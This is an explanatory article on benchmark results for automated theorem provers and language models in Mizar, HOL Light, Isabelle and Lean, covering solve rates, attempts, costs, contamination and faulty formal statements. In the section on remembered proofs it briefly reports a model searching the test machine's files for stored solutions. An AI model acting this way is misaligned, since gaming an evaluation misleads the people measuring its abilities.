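Most of the successes came quickly. The first part of the portfolio solved 1,013 of the held-out theorems in two seconds. The first 13 parts, which take 29 seconds altogether, solved 1,436, or 49.6%. The other 82 parts used the remaining 391 seconds and solved another 254.

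The strongest single method solved 1,178 of the 2,896 held-out theorems in 30 seconds. That is 40.7%, not the 39.5% printed in the paper, and it matches the result of the whole 420-second portfolio of 2013.

### Where the improvement came from

Results on the development set roughly show how much each component contributed. With the new premise selections but no learned guidance, E could solve 49.4% of the problems in 420 seconds and Vampire 53.0%. E guided by neural networks could solve 57.7%. These figures are slightly too high because the team chose the best schedule for each prover on the same problems. Still, ordinary provers with well-chosen premises seem to account for at least half of the gain since 2013, though some of that half comes from improvements to the provers themselves over the decade.

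Although the time limits match, the comparison with 2013 is inexact, partly because the 2023 models trained on a random 90% of the library and could learn from proofs that come after the theorem being tested. This probably matters little. In one check of naive Bayes, the top 100 suggestions covered 83.5% of the needed premises when the training data included later proofs and 82.7% when it did not.

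The difference in hardware is a larger concern. The 420 seconds are processor time, but the neural networks ran on four graphics cards, which the 2013 system did not use. Jakubův and colleagues do not report how the portfolio would perform without them.

### Newer theorems

A system trained for months on one library might have adapted to that library's conventions. To check this, Jakubův and colleagues took 13,370 theorems from 242 articles added to Mizar after the fixed version. More than half of these theorems use terms that did not appear in the models' training data. The test used the human-premises setting, with 120 seconds per theorem.

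| | ENIGMA | E without learning | ENIGMA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version of the library | 59.7% | 38.2% | 56% more theorems |
| 13,370 newer theorems | 44.4% | 28.1% | 58% more theorems |

ENIGMA's solve rate fell by 15 points on the newer theorems. The rate for plain E, which has no training data to memorise, fell by about the same proportion. This suggests that ENIGMA's rate fell because the newer theorems are harder, not because it had merely memorised the old library. ENIGMA's relative lead over E did not shrink, even though its training data included most of the old theorems and none of the new ones.

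The test also shows how much a solve rate depends on the library version. ENIGMA's rate was 59.7% on the old version and 44.4% on the new articles, a drop that could be mistaken for a decline in the program, which was the same in both cases.

### Counting every success

The studies also report a larger number, the share of theorems that at least one method solved in at least one experiment. It includes runs with human premises and has no overall time limit.

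| Measure on the fixed Mizar version | 2013 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method, 30 seconds, whole-library setting | 27.3% | 40.7% | not measured |
| Portfolio, 420 seconds, whole-library setting | 40.6% | 58.4% | not measured |
| Any attempt, human or machine choice of premises | 56.2% | 75.5% | 80.7% |

The 2024 figure comes from Jakubův, Janota and Urban, who concentrated on the 14,163 theorems that no prover had solved. They used cvc5, which works differently from E and Vampire. It replaces "for every x" with particular values of x, then checks whether the resulting statements contradict each other. Guessing which values to try is the hard part. For the theorem about even numbers, cvc5 would have to try j + k as the value of x in the denial of the claim.

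cvc5 has hundreds of settings that affect those guesses. A program called Grackle searched for good combinations by changing the settings, testing them on problems that cvc5 could already solve, and trying the best ones on harder problems. The best combination solved 14% more of the hard problems than the best standard one. In all, cvc5 proved 3,021 theorems that had resisted every earlier attempt, bringing the union to 46,738. About half of the 3,021 needed only the standard settings that cvc5 uses in competitions. For those theorems, using a different kind of prover was enough.

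Every new experiment adds to a union of this kind or leaves it unchanged, even if the new method is worse on average than the old ones. A theorem that one run out of hundreds solved after ten minutes counts as much as one that every prover solves immediately. The union is a good guide to which theorems current methods can solve, but it does not give the chance of solving a new theorem, because nobody can run all those experiments on it.

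In *Percentage of Mizar theorems solved*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute (2024) objected to comparing the 75% figure with the scores of single systems. Rute, who develops learning systems for proof assistants, pointed out that other benchmarks would show similarly high rates if someone pooled every solver ever tried on them. In his own work on Rocq, 25 solvers had a combined solve rate of 50%, almost twice that of the best one, but used 25 times as much computation. Lasse Blaauwbroek added in the same discussion that the 75% relied on human premises.

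Urban replied by email, and Rute posted the answer. Urban agreed that the 75% had no time limit and called it "just an interesting number". For the 58.4%, however, the whole portfolio had to choose its own premises and run within 420 seconds. Urban wrote that combining strategies within a fixed time is standard practice in prover competitions, and that finding strategies that complement each other is itself a research problem.

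This seems a fair defence of the 58.4%. To the user, a portfolio with a time limit is a single program that takes a theorem and either returns a proof or gives up after seven minutes. Rute came to agree that researchers working on language models had forgotten how much diversity helps, but still hoped for one general method to replace the collection. We cannot tell from the solve rate which goal is better, because it would be the same for one general method as for 95 specialised ones that together solved the same number of theorems.

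### Flyspeck

The series of counts for HOL is shorter than the one for Mizar. *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2012) reports tests of provers on 14,185 theorems from the Flyspeck proof of the Kepler conjecture and the parts of the HOL Light library it needs. When premises had to be selected from the whole library, 14 methods running in parallel for 30 seconds solved 39% of the theorems. Given the premises used in the human proofs, a collection of provers solved about 50% of a random sample of 1,419 theorems. All methods in both settings together solved about 56% of that sample.

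Translation from HOL Light's higher-order logic was a bigger obstacle than translation from Mizar. Kaliszyk and Urban ran Paradox, a program that looks for counterexamples, on the problems whose premises came from human proofs. It showed that no prover could solve 2,614 of them (18%) as translated. The original theorems all had proofs in HOL Light, but the translations lacked something those proofs needed.

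A year later the solve rate had risen to 47%. Kaliszyk and Urban, in *Stronger Automation for Flyspeck by Feature Weighting and Strategy Evolution*, got most of this increase by changing how the nearest-neighbour method measures similarity. The original version counted the symbols and expressions that two theorems shared. But nearly every theorem contains an equals sign, so sharing one means very little. The new version weighted each symbol by

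log(N / n)

where N is the number of formulas in the library and n the number that contain the symbol. In a library of 20,000 formulas, using logarithms to base 10, a symbol found in half of them has a weight of 0.3 and a symbol found in 20 has a weight of 3. Search engines have long used the same formula to discount common words. It took about five lines of code and raised the solve rate from 39.0% to 45.5%. Automatically tuned strategies for E added the rest.

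The 47% figure comes from the sample, in which the 14 best methods solved 665 theorems, though it is often quoted for all of Flyspeck's roughly 14,000. The researchers also chose those methods using the same sample, a practice that overstated the Mizar result by a few points, so the figure for the whole library was probably somewhat lower.

### Isabelle and Lean in 2026

Researchers now test language models on Isabelle's libraries too. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a language model proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.7%) about seL4, an operating system component with a formal proof of correctness. The model had up to 256 attempts at each theorem. With 64 attempts it proved 46.4%, so a language model's score depends on the number of attempts much as a prover's depends on time.

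In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) tested Vampire on most of Lean's Mathlib library. Their tool translates each theorem for Vampire, runs the prover and rebuilds its proof in a form that Lean's kernel can check. A mistake in the translation or in Vampire can therefore make the tool miss a proof but cannot produce a false success, a guarantee that the Mizar experiments lack.

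The Vampire tool solved 96,289 of 196,083 theorems (49%) with a limit of 10 seconds each. Together with five other automatic tools for Lean, including `grind`, run with the same limit, it solved 124,854 (64%). Only the Vampire tool solved 21,158 of those. As with cvc5 on the Mizar library, a prover that works differently from the others solved many theorems that they did not.

This was the human-premises setting, so the result is best compared, though only loosely, with the 59.7% that ENIGMA reached on Mizar in 120 seconds. The Lean tools had a twelfth of the time, but besides the premises of the human proof, they could also use facts that Mathlib's authors had marked for automatic use. Bodingbauer and Kovács note that an earlier theorem is sometimes equivalent to the one being proved, which makes the problem trivial. They also excluded theorems that some of the tools could not handle in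 the test.

### Urban's prediction

In December 2013, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked Josef Urban what to expect from the next 20 years, in an interview titled *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*. Provers could then solve 47% of the theorems in Flyspeck and 40% of those in Mizar. Urban made what he called a "concrete and refutable prediction" that within 20 years they would solve 80% of both, on the same versions of the libraries and with the same hardware and resources.

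This forecast is easier to test than most about artificial intelligence because the theorems are fixed, a program checks the proofs, and the hardware condition rules out success through faster computers alone. Urban later offered bets, due in 2034, on the 80% target. In his reply to Rute, he confirmed that the target applies to the whole-library setting with 420 seconds, so the 80.7% union of 2024 does not meet it.

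The Mizar rate had to rise by 39.4 points in 20 years, and by 2023 it had risen by 17.8, to 58.4%. Urban had already announced that figure in a 2021 project report, when a steady climb would have reached only about 56%, so the provers were slightly ahead of schedule. If the figure is dated to 2023, they were slightly behind, because a steady climb would have reached about 60% by then. Two data points cannot show whether the pace has held since 2021, and the remaining theorems are presumably harder.

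The hardware condition is the most likely source of dispute. The 2023 system already used graphics cards. A large language model might do far better, but it could hardly run within seven minutes on a 2013 processor. It may also have seen the Mizar proofs in its training data. On Flyspeck, reaching 80% would probably also require a better translation, because 18% of the problems with human premises had no proof in the 2012 version.

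### What one solved theorem is worth

In the same interview, Urban described the solved Flyspeck theorems as small lemmas that have to be "quite easy to prove from other lemmas" already in the library. A solve rate gives such a lemma the same weight as a major theorem.

In the 2013 Mizar study, provers had solved 28,892 of the 52,248 named theorems (55%), but the human proofs of those theorems made up only 23% of all lines of proof. The human proofs averaged about 10 lines for solved theorems and 43 for unsolved ones. The solve rate therefore overstates the provers' share of the work, as measured by lines of human proof.

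The 3,021 theorems that cvc5 added in 2024 raised the union by only five percentage points, but their human proofs average 41 lines, and 127 of the proofs run to more than 100. By this measure, the added theorems were much more like those that provers had failed on in 2013 than those that provers had already solved.

The length of a human proof is an imperfect guide to a theorem's difficulty. The human proof of one Mizar theorem about rearranging functions has 534 lines, while the prover's version relies on just five earlier facts. The human author had repeated a long argument from an earlier theorem with small changes. The prover instead used the symmetry between the two theorems to derive one from the other, which Kaliszyk and Urban describe as discovering a new mathematical trick. This improves on the human proof, but it was possible only because someone had already proved the earlier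 theorem.

The statement of a lemma can also contain the main idea. In 1922 Kazimierz Kuratowski showed that repeatedly taking closures and complements, starting from any set in a topological space, gives at most 14 different sets. One theorem that cvc5 proved, from the Mizar version of this result, is that the closure or complement of any set in a certain family of 14 is also in the family. The human proof has 131 lines, and checking all the cases is laborious. But the Mizar definition already lists the 14 sets, so cvc5 did not have to find them. Jakubův and colleagues think provers may soon be able to do that too.

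Dividing a large theorem into provable lemmas is a substantial part of a mathematician's work, but a test on an existing library leaves it out because the library already contains the lemmas. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, included this work by connecting a language model to a proof checker and having it formalise a large part of a topology textbook. The textbook supplied the main theorems and an outline of their proofs, but the system had to produce a formal version of every step in between. The output contains more than 1,500 lemmas and theorems, including a proof of the Tietze extension theorem that runs to over 10,000 lines. A solve rate does not naturally measure this work, because the list of lemmas did not exist until the system wrote it.

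## Scores of language models on Lean problem sets

The tests of E and Vampire use whole libraries, where most theorems are small lemmas. Developers of language models usually test on a few hundred selected problems instead, written in Lean. One reason is that Mathlib's proofs are public, so a model may have seen them in training, whereas many of the selected problems had no public formal proof when the set came out. Another is that people have some idea of what it takes to solve an olympiad problem or prove a theorem from a graduate course. The drawback is that the score depends on who chose the problems and applies only to those problems and perhaps others like them, whereas a solve rate for Mizar covers a whole library.

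### Competition problems

The best known of the early sets, miniF2F, contains 488 problems from competitions and courses, 244 of them for testing. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, collects the scores that developers have reported on the test problems. The earliest, from September 2021, is 29.2%. In July 2025 ByteDance reported that its Seed-Prover had solved 243 of the 244, or 99.6%. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) left miniF2F out of their evaluation in *h1* because systems now solve almost all of it, so it can no longer separate good systems from better ones.

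ProofNet, from 2023, has 371 examples from undergraduate mathematics. Each pairs an informal statement and proof with a formal statement in Lean 3, an older version of the language. The set can therefore test both translation into Lean and proof. Moalla and colleagues do not use it.

The *PutnamBench* project page lists 672 Lean 4 problems from the Putnam, the leading mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America. *PutnamBench* slides from 2024 report that no method tested solved more than 1% of the problems. By January 2026, the best system on the public leaderboard, Aleph Prover, had solved 668, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). *Aleph prover*, a page by the system's developer, Logical Intelligence, reports that it had solved all 672 as of 25 August 2026. By 30 September, five systems had reported perfect scores,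 according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). Four of them worked from statements that included the final answer, so they did not have to find it when a problem asked for a number or formula.

### Harder sets from 2025 and 2026

As scores on the competition sets neared the maximum, researchers turned to university mathematics. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) sorted algebra problems from textbooks, exams and research papers into three levels in *FATE*. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate exams, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. They tested eight models in 2025, with 64 attempts per problem. The best models solved 3% of FATE-H, and none solved any problem in FATE-X.

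A high score on an easy set can be a poor predictor of scores on harder ones. Goedel-Prover-V2, one of the eight, reached 92.6% on miniF2F but solved only 86 PutnamBench problems (13%), 2% of FATE-H and none of FATE-X. Its developers and testers allowed fewer attempts on the harder sets (1,024 on miniF2F, 184 on PutnamBench and 64 on FATE), but this difference probably explains only a small part of the drop.

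*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LCS-Bench, a set of 1,271 tasks built from a single logic textbook. Some tasks involve translating the book into Lean, and others involve proving its results. The Lean version of the book does not rely on Mathlib, so a model has to work with definitions specific to the project. The proving tasks cover 81 of the book's 145 formalised theorems and lemmas. They include only results that the team had proved, so some of the hardest are missing.

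*Live Lean Triathlon*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues, has 110 theorems, most of them from Wikipedia. A model receives the formal statement alone, with a list of formal lemmas leading up to it, or with a written proof. AutoformBench, by Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), has 341 theorems from 24 advanced textbooks, lecture notes and similar works, chosen because Mathlib lacks much of the theory their proofs need.

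| Problem set | Problems | Best result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test half) | 244 | 243, Seed-Prover, July 2025 | Jiang, Liang and colleagues |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 672, several systems, August–September 2026 | *Numina Fuse* |
| FATE-X | 100 | 90, GPT-5.6 Sol, October 2026 | Moalla and colleagues |
| AutoformBench | 341 | 281, GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | Arnal and colleagues |
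| LCS-Bench, translating one textbook item | 327 | 20.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, 2026 | Feng and colleagues |
| LCS-Bench, proving single statements | 420 | 74.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Feng and colleagues |
| LCS-Bench, proving whole textbook items | 81 | 33.3%, Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Feng and colleagues |

Live Lean Triathlon is not in the table because it reports results for only 20 of its 110 theorems. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 8 of the 20 from the bare statement and 14 with either kind of help. DeepSeek v4 Pro proved more from the bare statement than Claude did with the list of lemmas.

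PutnamBench and miniF2F are now essentially solved, and FATE-X is close. The LCS-Bench scores are low partly because Feng and colleagues gave the models only 20 turns on each proof, and Claude's score on whole items was still rising at that limit. The translation score may also be too low, because the team's checker compares a model's translation with a reference version and can reject a correct one that takes a different form.

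Jiang, He and colleagues also gave FATE problems to PhD students and postdocs in algebra, who solved 21% of those from FATE-X. This score is not directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 90% in the table, because the people had an average of half an hour per problem and wrote in ordinary language, while the model worked in Lean at an average cost of $38 per problem.

### Counting attempts

Because language models generate text partly at random, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts gives an accepted proof. They make n attempts at a problem, count the c that succeed, and calculate

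pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs miss the success, so pass@2 is 50%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's score. If each attempt at any problem has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. But if the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, its score stays at 5% however many attempts it makes.

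When a model works on problems for a long time and can correct its own mistakes, it seems to solve some nearly every time and fail others nearly every time. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on 72 AutoformBench tasks. It solved 43, 44 and 43 of them, and 45 at least once. If each task had an independent 60% chance of success in every run, the model would have solved about 67 at least once.

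The choice of k can also change how two systems compare. Moalla and colleagues tested h1, a simple evaluation harness that connects a language model to Lean, on six open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They compared the results with those published for another simple harness, the basic agent of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate was 69% for h1 and 36% for the basic agent. With ten attempts, the rates were 83% and 82%. The rate for h1 could not exceed 83%, or five of the six problems, because Lean timed out in all 16 attempts at the sixth.

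### Budgets

An attempt can be a single reply or several days of work. One attempt with Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, and one with AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work. Both teams report the result as pass@1. In h1, one successful attempt took 95 hours. Older miniF2F scores are also hard to compare, because some developers counted complete proofs and others counted steps in a search. Jiang, Liang and colleagues warn that their list of scores is a historical record, not a controlled ranking.

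A spending limit is more informative than a number of attempts. On the January 2026 leaderboard, Aleph Prover appears three times, with different limits per problem:

| Limit per problem | PutnamBench problems solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 (74%) | $23 |
| $400 | 637 (95%) | $54 |
| $1,400 | 668 (99%) | $68 |

The first and last rows differ by more than many competing systems do. When several systems solve every problem, cost is the main thing left to compare. Logical Intelligence reports an average cost of about $74 per problem for its complete run in August. Moalla and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to solve 670 of the problems in a single run each and the last two with extra attempts, at an estimated $18 per problem including failures.

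Arnal and colleagues spent $125,606 on their main evaluation of nine models, and 62% of that went to runs that did not produce a proof. An average cost over successful runs alone would leave out this spending.

Scores under a dollar limit depend on prices as well as on the models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Fable 5 solved almost the same number of AutoformBench tasks, 180 and 181, with a limit of $200 each. But on the 129 tasks that all nine models solved, Fable typically cost 8.6 times as much as the cheapest model on the same task, which was usually DeepSeek. A price cut would let the same Fable model do more work within the limit.

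### Tools and repair

Letting a model see Lean's error messages has an even larger effect. Arnal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the 230 AutoformBench tasks with a single proof to fill in. It solved 6 when it had to write the whole solution in one reply, and 163 when it could run Lean, read the errors and revise its work.

They then removed some of the model's tools and reran it on the 72-task sample, where it normally solved 43 or 44. Without a special search tool for Mathlib it solved 44, since it could still search the files directly. It solved 45 without the tool for testing small pieces of code, and 39 without the tool for compiling the whole project. Without either of those two tools it could not run Lean, and it solved 4. The model, tasks and spending limit were the same each time, so these results are good evidence of which tools matter.

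A model that scores low without feedback may still know the mathematics, because it may have to write hundreds of lines of Lean without one wrong lemma name. *LEAP* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in 128 separate attempts at each. In h1, where it could correct its mistakes, the same model solved all 12 in one run per problem. The rise on FATE-X from 0% in 2025 to 90% in 2026 is also partly due to feedback, since the 2025 test asked for complete proofs without it.

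Small details of a harness can also have a large effect on scores. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 100 PutnamBench problems in two harnesses, with a limit of $20 per problem. It solved 18 in AxProverBase and 69 in h1. AxProverBase has the model rewrite the complete proof after each round, including the line that loads the library, and 42% of the failed compilations stopped at a mistake in that line. In h1 the file already loads all of Mathlib, and the model edits only the parts it wants to change. On one problem from 1972, the model spent its full $20 in AxProverBase on 287 failed versions, 175 of them with a bad library line, but solved the problem in h1 for 15 cents.

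### Sampling error

Even with a fixed harness and budget, a score on a few hundred problems is only an estimate of a system's success rate on all problems of the same kind. If a system solves 90% of 244 problems, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 244), or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or roughly 4 points either way. The margin is much wider on smaller sets. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 of the 23 graduate-level theorems in FormalQualBench, a rate of 61% with a margin of about 20 points.

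The formula assumes that the problems are independent, which is doubtful when many of them come from the same book. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 AutoformBench tasks from a course on high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 from a course on elliptic curves. The formula gives a margin of 4 points for the model's overall rate of 82%, but a different set of 24 sources could easily change the rate by more than that.

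When two systems attempt the same problems, it is better to look at the problems that only one of them solved. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in their own harness and in Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool. It solved 211 tasks in their harness and 218 in Claude Code, including 13 that it solved only in their harness and 20 that it solved only in Claude Code. If we flipped a fair coin for each of these 33 tasks, we would get a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time, so the lead of seven tasks is weak evidence that Claude Code is better.

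### Remembered proofs

A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of where it came from. A model that copies the Lean textbook's proof about even numbers from memory passes, just like a model that works it out. In cases of contamination, where the training data contains test problems or their solutions, the model may have seen only the problem, or an informal solution, or a complete formal proof that it can reproduce.

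Outsiders usually cannot check whether a leading model's training data included the benchmark problems, because the companies that make these models do not publish the data. Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure how much exposure to the benchmarks affected their results.

For a system trained from scratch, a random split like the one in the Mizar experiments keeps the test proofs out of the training data, but the training data may still contain closely related proofs. For example, if a library proves one theorem about the rows of a matrix and a matching one about the columns, the split can put the first in the training data and the second in the test set.

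Testing only on theorems written after the training data reduces this problem, but the newer theorems may also be harder. When ENIGMA did worse on newer Mizar theorems, plain E served as a control for difficulty because it does not learn from data. A language model has no untrained version that could serve as such a control.

Newly written problems give the clearest evidence. By the end of the Putnam competition on 6 December 2025, the system in Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* had solved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean, and it solved the other 4 in the following days. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports solving all 12 with internet search switched off. In h1, GPT-5.2 also solved all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 6 problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moalla and colleagues chose these two models because they predate the problems or their published solutions.

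So leading systems can solve new competition problems without having memorised the solutions. There are too few problems to give a precise success rate, though, since a system that solves 80% of such problems would get all 12 right about 7% of the time.

These results also leave open how much remembering solutions helps on older problems. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 in h1 allow a rough comparison. It solved 61 of 100 older Putnam problems with a limit of $20 each, and 7 of the 12 problems from 2025 at an average cost of $119. The 2025 problems may have cost more because the model had seen solutions to some of the older ones, or because the new ones were harder, but twelve problems are too few to tell.

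Unsolved problems should be safer still, since there is no solution to remember. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a public collection, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved eight of them. But a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution. Jiang, Liang and colleagues describe an earlier project that used AI to screen 700 supposedly open Erdős problems. It addressed 13, and the researchers found previously published solutions for eight of those.

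A model may also try to look up an answer during the test. Moalla and colleagues noticed that the model in h1 sometimes used Lean to search the computer's files for a stored solution. They had already cut off internet access and removed the solutions, so they changed the instructions to tell the model there was nothing to find.

Some newer sets are meant to contain problems whose formal proofs models have not seen in training. For Live Lean Triathlon, Cao and colleagues looked for theorems without a public formal proof. They restrict access to the set and plan to add 20 statements every six months. Lean's public leaderboard, lean-eval, also accepts new problems. But Live Lean Triathlon includes classic theorems with proofs in many textbooks, and lean-eval gives preference to problems with a published informal solution. A good score on either set therefore shows that a model can turn known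 mathematics into formal proofs, which is a different skill from finding the argument.

### Building missing theory

Mathlib has most of the definitions needed for a Putnam problem but lacks large parts of graduate mathematics. AutoformBench tests whether a model can supply what its proof needs. Mathematicians with at least a PhD wrote each theorem in Lean, along with any definitions required to state it, and a second expert and the authors reviewed the result. The model receives this Lean file and the source passage, including its informal proof. It may add its own definitions and lemmas, but the task counts only if it fills every gap in the file. Comparator and a second, independent kernel then check the solution.

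Arnal and colleagues measured how much code the models' solutions needed. The median of GPT-6 Astra's 281 solutions has 300 lines of code that the proof uses, including 24 extra definitions and lemmas, and the longest has 2,640 lines. About 73% of the solutions introduce new definitions, and 94% of all the code is outside the proofs that the tasks asked for.

This is substantial work, but it probably contains less new theory than the line counts suggest. Breaking a long proof into lemmas also produces a lot of code outside the main proof, and those lemmas may be useless for anything else. The new definitions are better evidence of new theory, although some may be little more than abbreviations.

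The informal proofs made little difference. In a separate comparison, Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the source text and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash showed a similarly small gap. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to how much mathematics the models already know. If they are right, the test mostly measures the ability to formalise familiar mathematics, and withholding the source text would not make it a test of discovery.

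The paper acknowledges several limits of its problem set. The set includes only theorems that are practical to state in current Mathlib, so it does not represent all advanced mathematics. Because experts wrote the statements, it does not test whether a model can translate a theorem into Lean correctly. An accepted solution may also be too clumsy or too specialised for Mathlib. Each task is separate, so a model gains nothing by developing a general theory that would help prove several theorems. The paper identifies this kind of theory-building as the next thing to test.

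### Which system solves more, and why

All nine models in the AutoformBench evaluation had the same tasks, harness and spending limit, but some ran at their maximum reasoning setting and others at a lower one. Astra solved 281 tasks, 70 more than Opus 5 in second place. It solved 66 that no other model did and missed only one that another model solved. This lead is too large to be explained by sampling error, so Astra does prove more of these statements under these conditions.

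Astra may lead because it has learned more mathematics, was trained on more Lean code, or makes fewer small mistakes in long proofs. Any of these would raise its score, so the scores alone cannot show the cause. To find it, researchers have to change one thing at a time, as in the tests without tools, or examine what the models did.

Arnal and colleagues compared Opus 5's attempts in two harnesses. On 18 of the 20 tasks that it solved only in Claude Code, it had taken the same mathematical approach in the other harness but stopped before finishing the proof.

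## Audits of whether benchmark statements say what they should

The scores in the previous section count proofs of formal statements. People or language models wrote those statements by translating problems from ordinary language, and a proof checker cannot check whether the translations are correct. Researchers call a formal statement that differs in meaning from its informal problem a misformalisation. Audits of five well-known Lean benchmarks have found faulty statements in all of them, including nearly a third of the statements in ProofNet.

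### Common faults

The theorem about even numbers assumes that m and n are both even. Without the assumption about n, it would mean that an even number plus any number is even, which is false for 2 + 1. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, had a similar error. In one problem, 997 points lie in a plane, the midpoint of every pair is marked in red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the first Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so nobody could have proved the statement until the maintainers added the requirement.

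Omitting a condition can also make a problem easier, if the condition restricts what the solver has to find. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose order is a power of p.) The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, so a solver can choose p = 1. This gives the subgroup with just one element, which is normal in every group, so the exercise becomes trivial.

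Some problems have two parts, and the translation keeps only one. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad takes a triangle with sides a, b and c and asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

The original problem asks for a proof of an inequality and then asks when the two sides are equal, which happens only for equilateral triangles. The miniF2F statement includes only the inequality, so a model can get full marks without answering the second question.

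Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. If a theorem assumes that x is both less than 0 and greater than 0, it has a valid proof whatever its conclusion, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. An early version of another CombiBench problem had this fault. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose smallest period, the shortest shift that leaves the word unchanged, is N. The Lean statement assumed that no number below N is a period. But a shift of 0 places always leaves the word unchanged, so 0 counts as a period, which contradicts the assumption. A model derived the contradiction in a few lines and proved the theorem without any combinatorics.

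Lean's conventions cause other faults. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. These conventions save library authors from having to prove that each subtraction or division makes sense, but they can also change the meaning of a formula that looks right. In one exercise, P = t² − 12t + 180, and the task is to find the day t, from 1 to 6, on which P is 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In the Lean version, t is a natural number, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and P is 180. P is also 180 on every other day, because 12t is always larger than t². The formal statement, that P is 160 exactly when t is 2, is therefore false.

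Division by zero is behind a fault in another ProofNet exercise, which asks for a proof that

(Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²)(Σ bⱼ²/j)

where each sum runs from j = 1 to n. The usual Lean type for n numbered items starts counting at 0, so the translation sums from 0 to n − 1 instead. When n is 1, the only term has j = 0. If a₀ and b₀ are both 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is (0 × 1) × (1/0). Lean evaluates 1/0 as 0, so the claim becomes 1 ≤ 0.

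### Five benchmarks in thirteen versions

To look for such faults on a large scale, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for known hazards. For example, when one program finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that b is at most a, and issues a warning if it cannot. Another program, separate from the counterexample search described earlier, tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions.

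The programs produced 4,833 warnings on 13 versions of five benchmarks. In 398 cases, they also certified that the statement was defective. Half of these, 199, are axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems released by the AI company DeepSeek. Its files declare these facts as axioms instead of leaving them to be proved, so a solver could simply cite them. Another 79 cases are counterexamples.

The table shows eight of the 13 versions.

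| Version | Problems | Warnings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| ProofNet, Lean 4 port | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Yang's port, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Yang's port, later version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |

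The totals do not give an error rate, because the audit counted each version separately and the same fault can appear several times. Seven of the 13 are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain exactly the same statements, divided differently between training and testing.

The number of warnings also does not reliably indicate the number of faults. Certified defects fell from 13 to 6 between the two versions of Yang's port, while warnings rose from 79 to 135. Many warnings concern operations that are harmless in context.

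The programs that certify defects miss most misformalisations. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, reviewed the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet by hand and found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, or 31.8%. The programs certified only five defects in one of those versions. They do not take the informal problem as input, so they cannot detect when a translation omits part of it. A benchmark with no certified defects may still have many misformalisations.

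### Why faults push scores both ways

Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with certified defects, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original problems, because none of the statements was provable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. An unprovable statement lowers the score of any system that could have proved the intended one.

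Weakened statements raise pass rates. The researchers report that pass rates fell when they replaced weakened ProofNet statements with corrected ones from ProofNet#, but they do not give the figures.

Errors that make statements impossible to prove and errors that make them too easy can cancel out in a system's score. Suppose a system would solve 60 of 100 problems if every statement were right. Five of the statements are impossible to prove, including three that the system would otherwise have solved. Another ten are too easy, and the system solves nine of them instead of six. Its score is still 60, although 15 of the statements are wrong.

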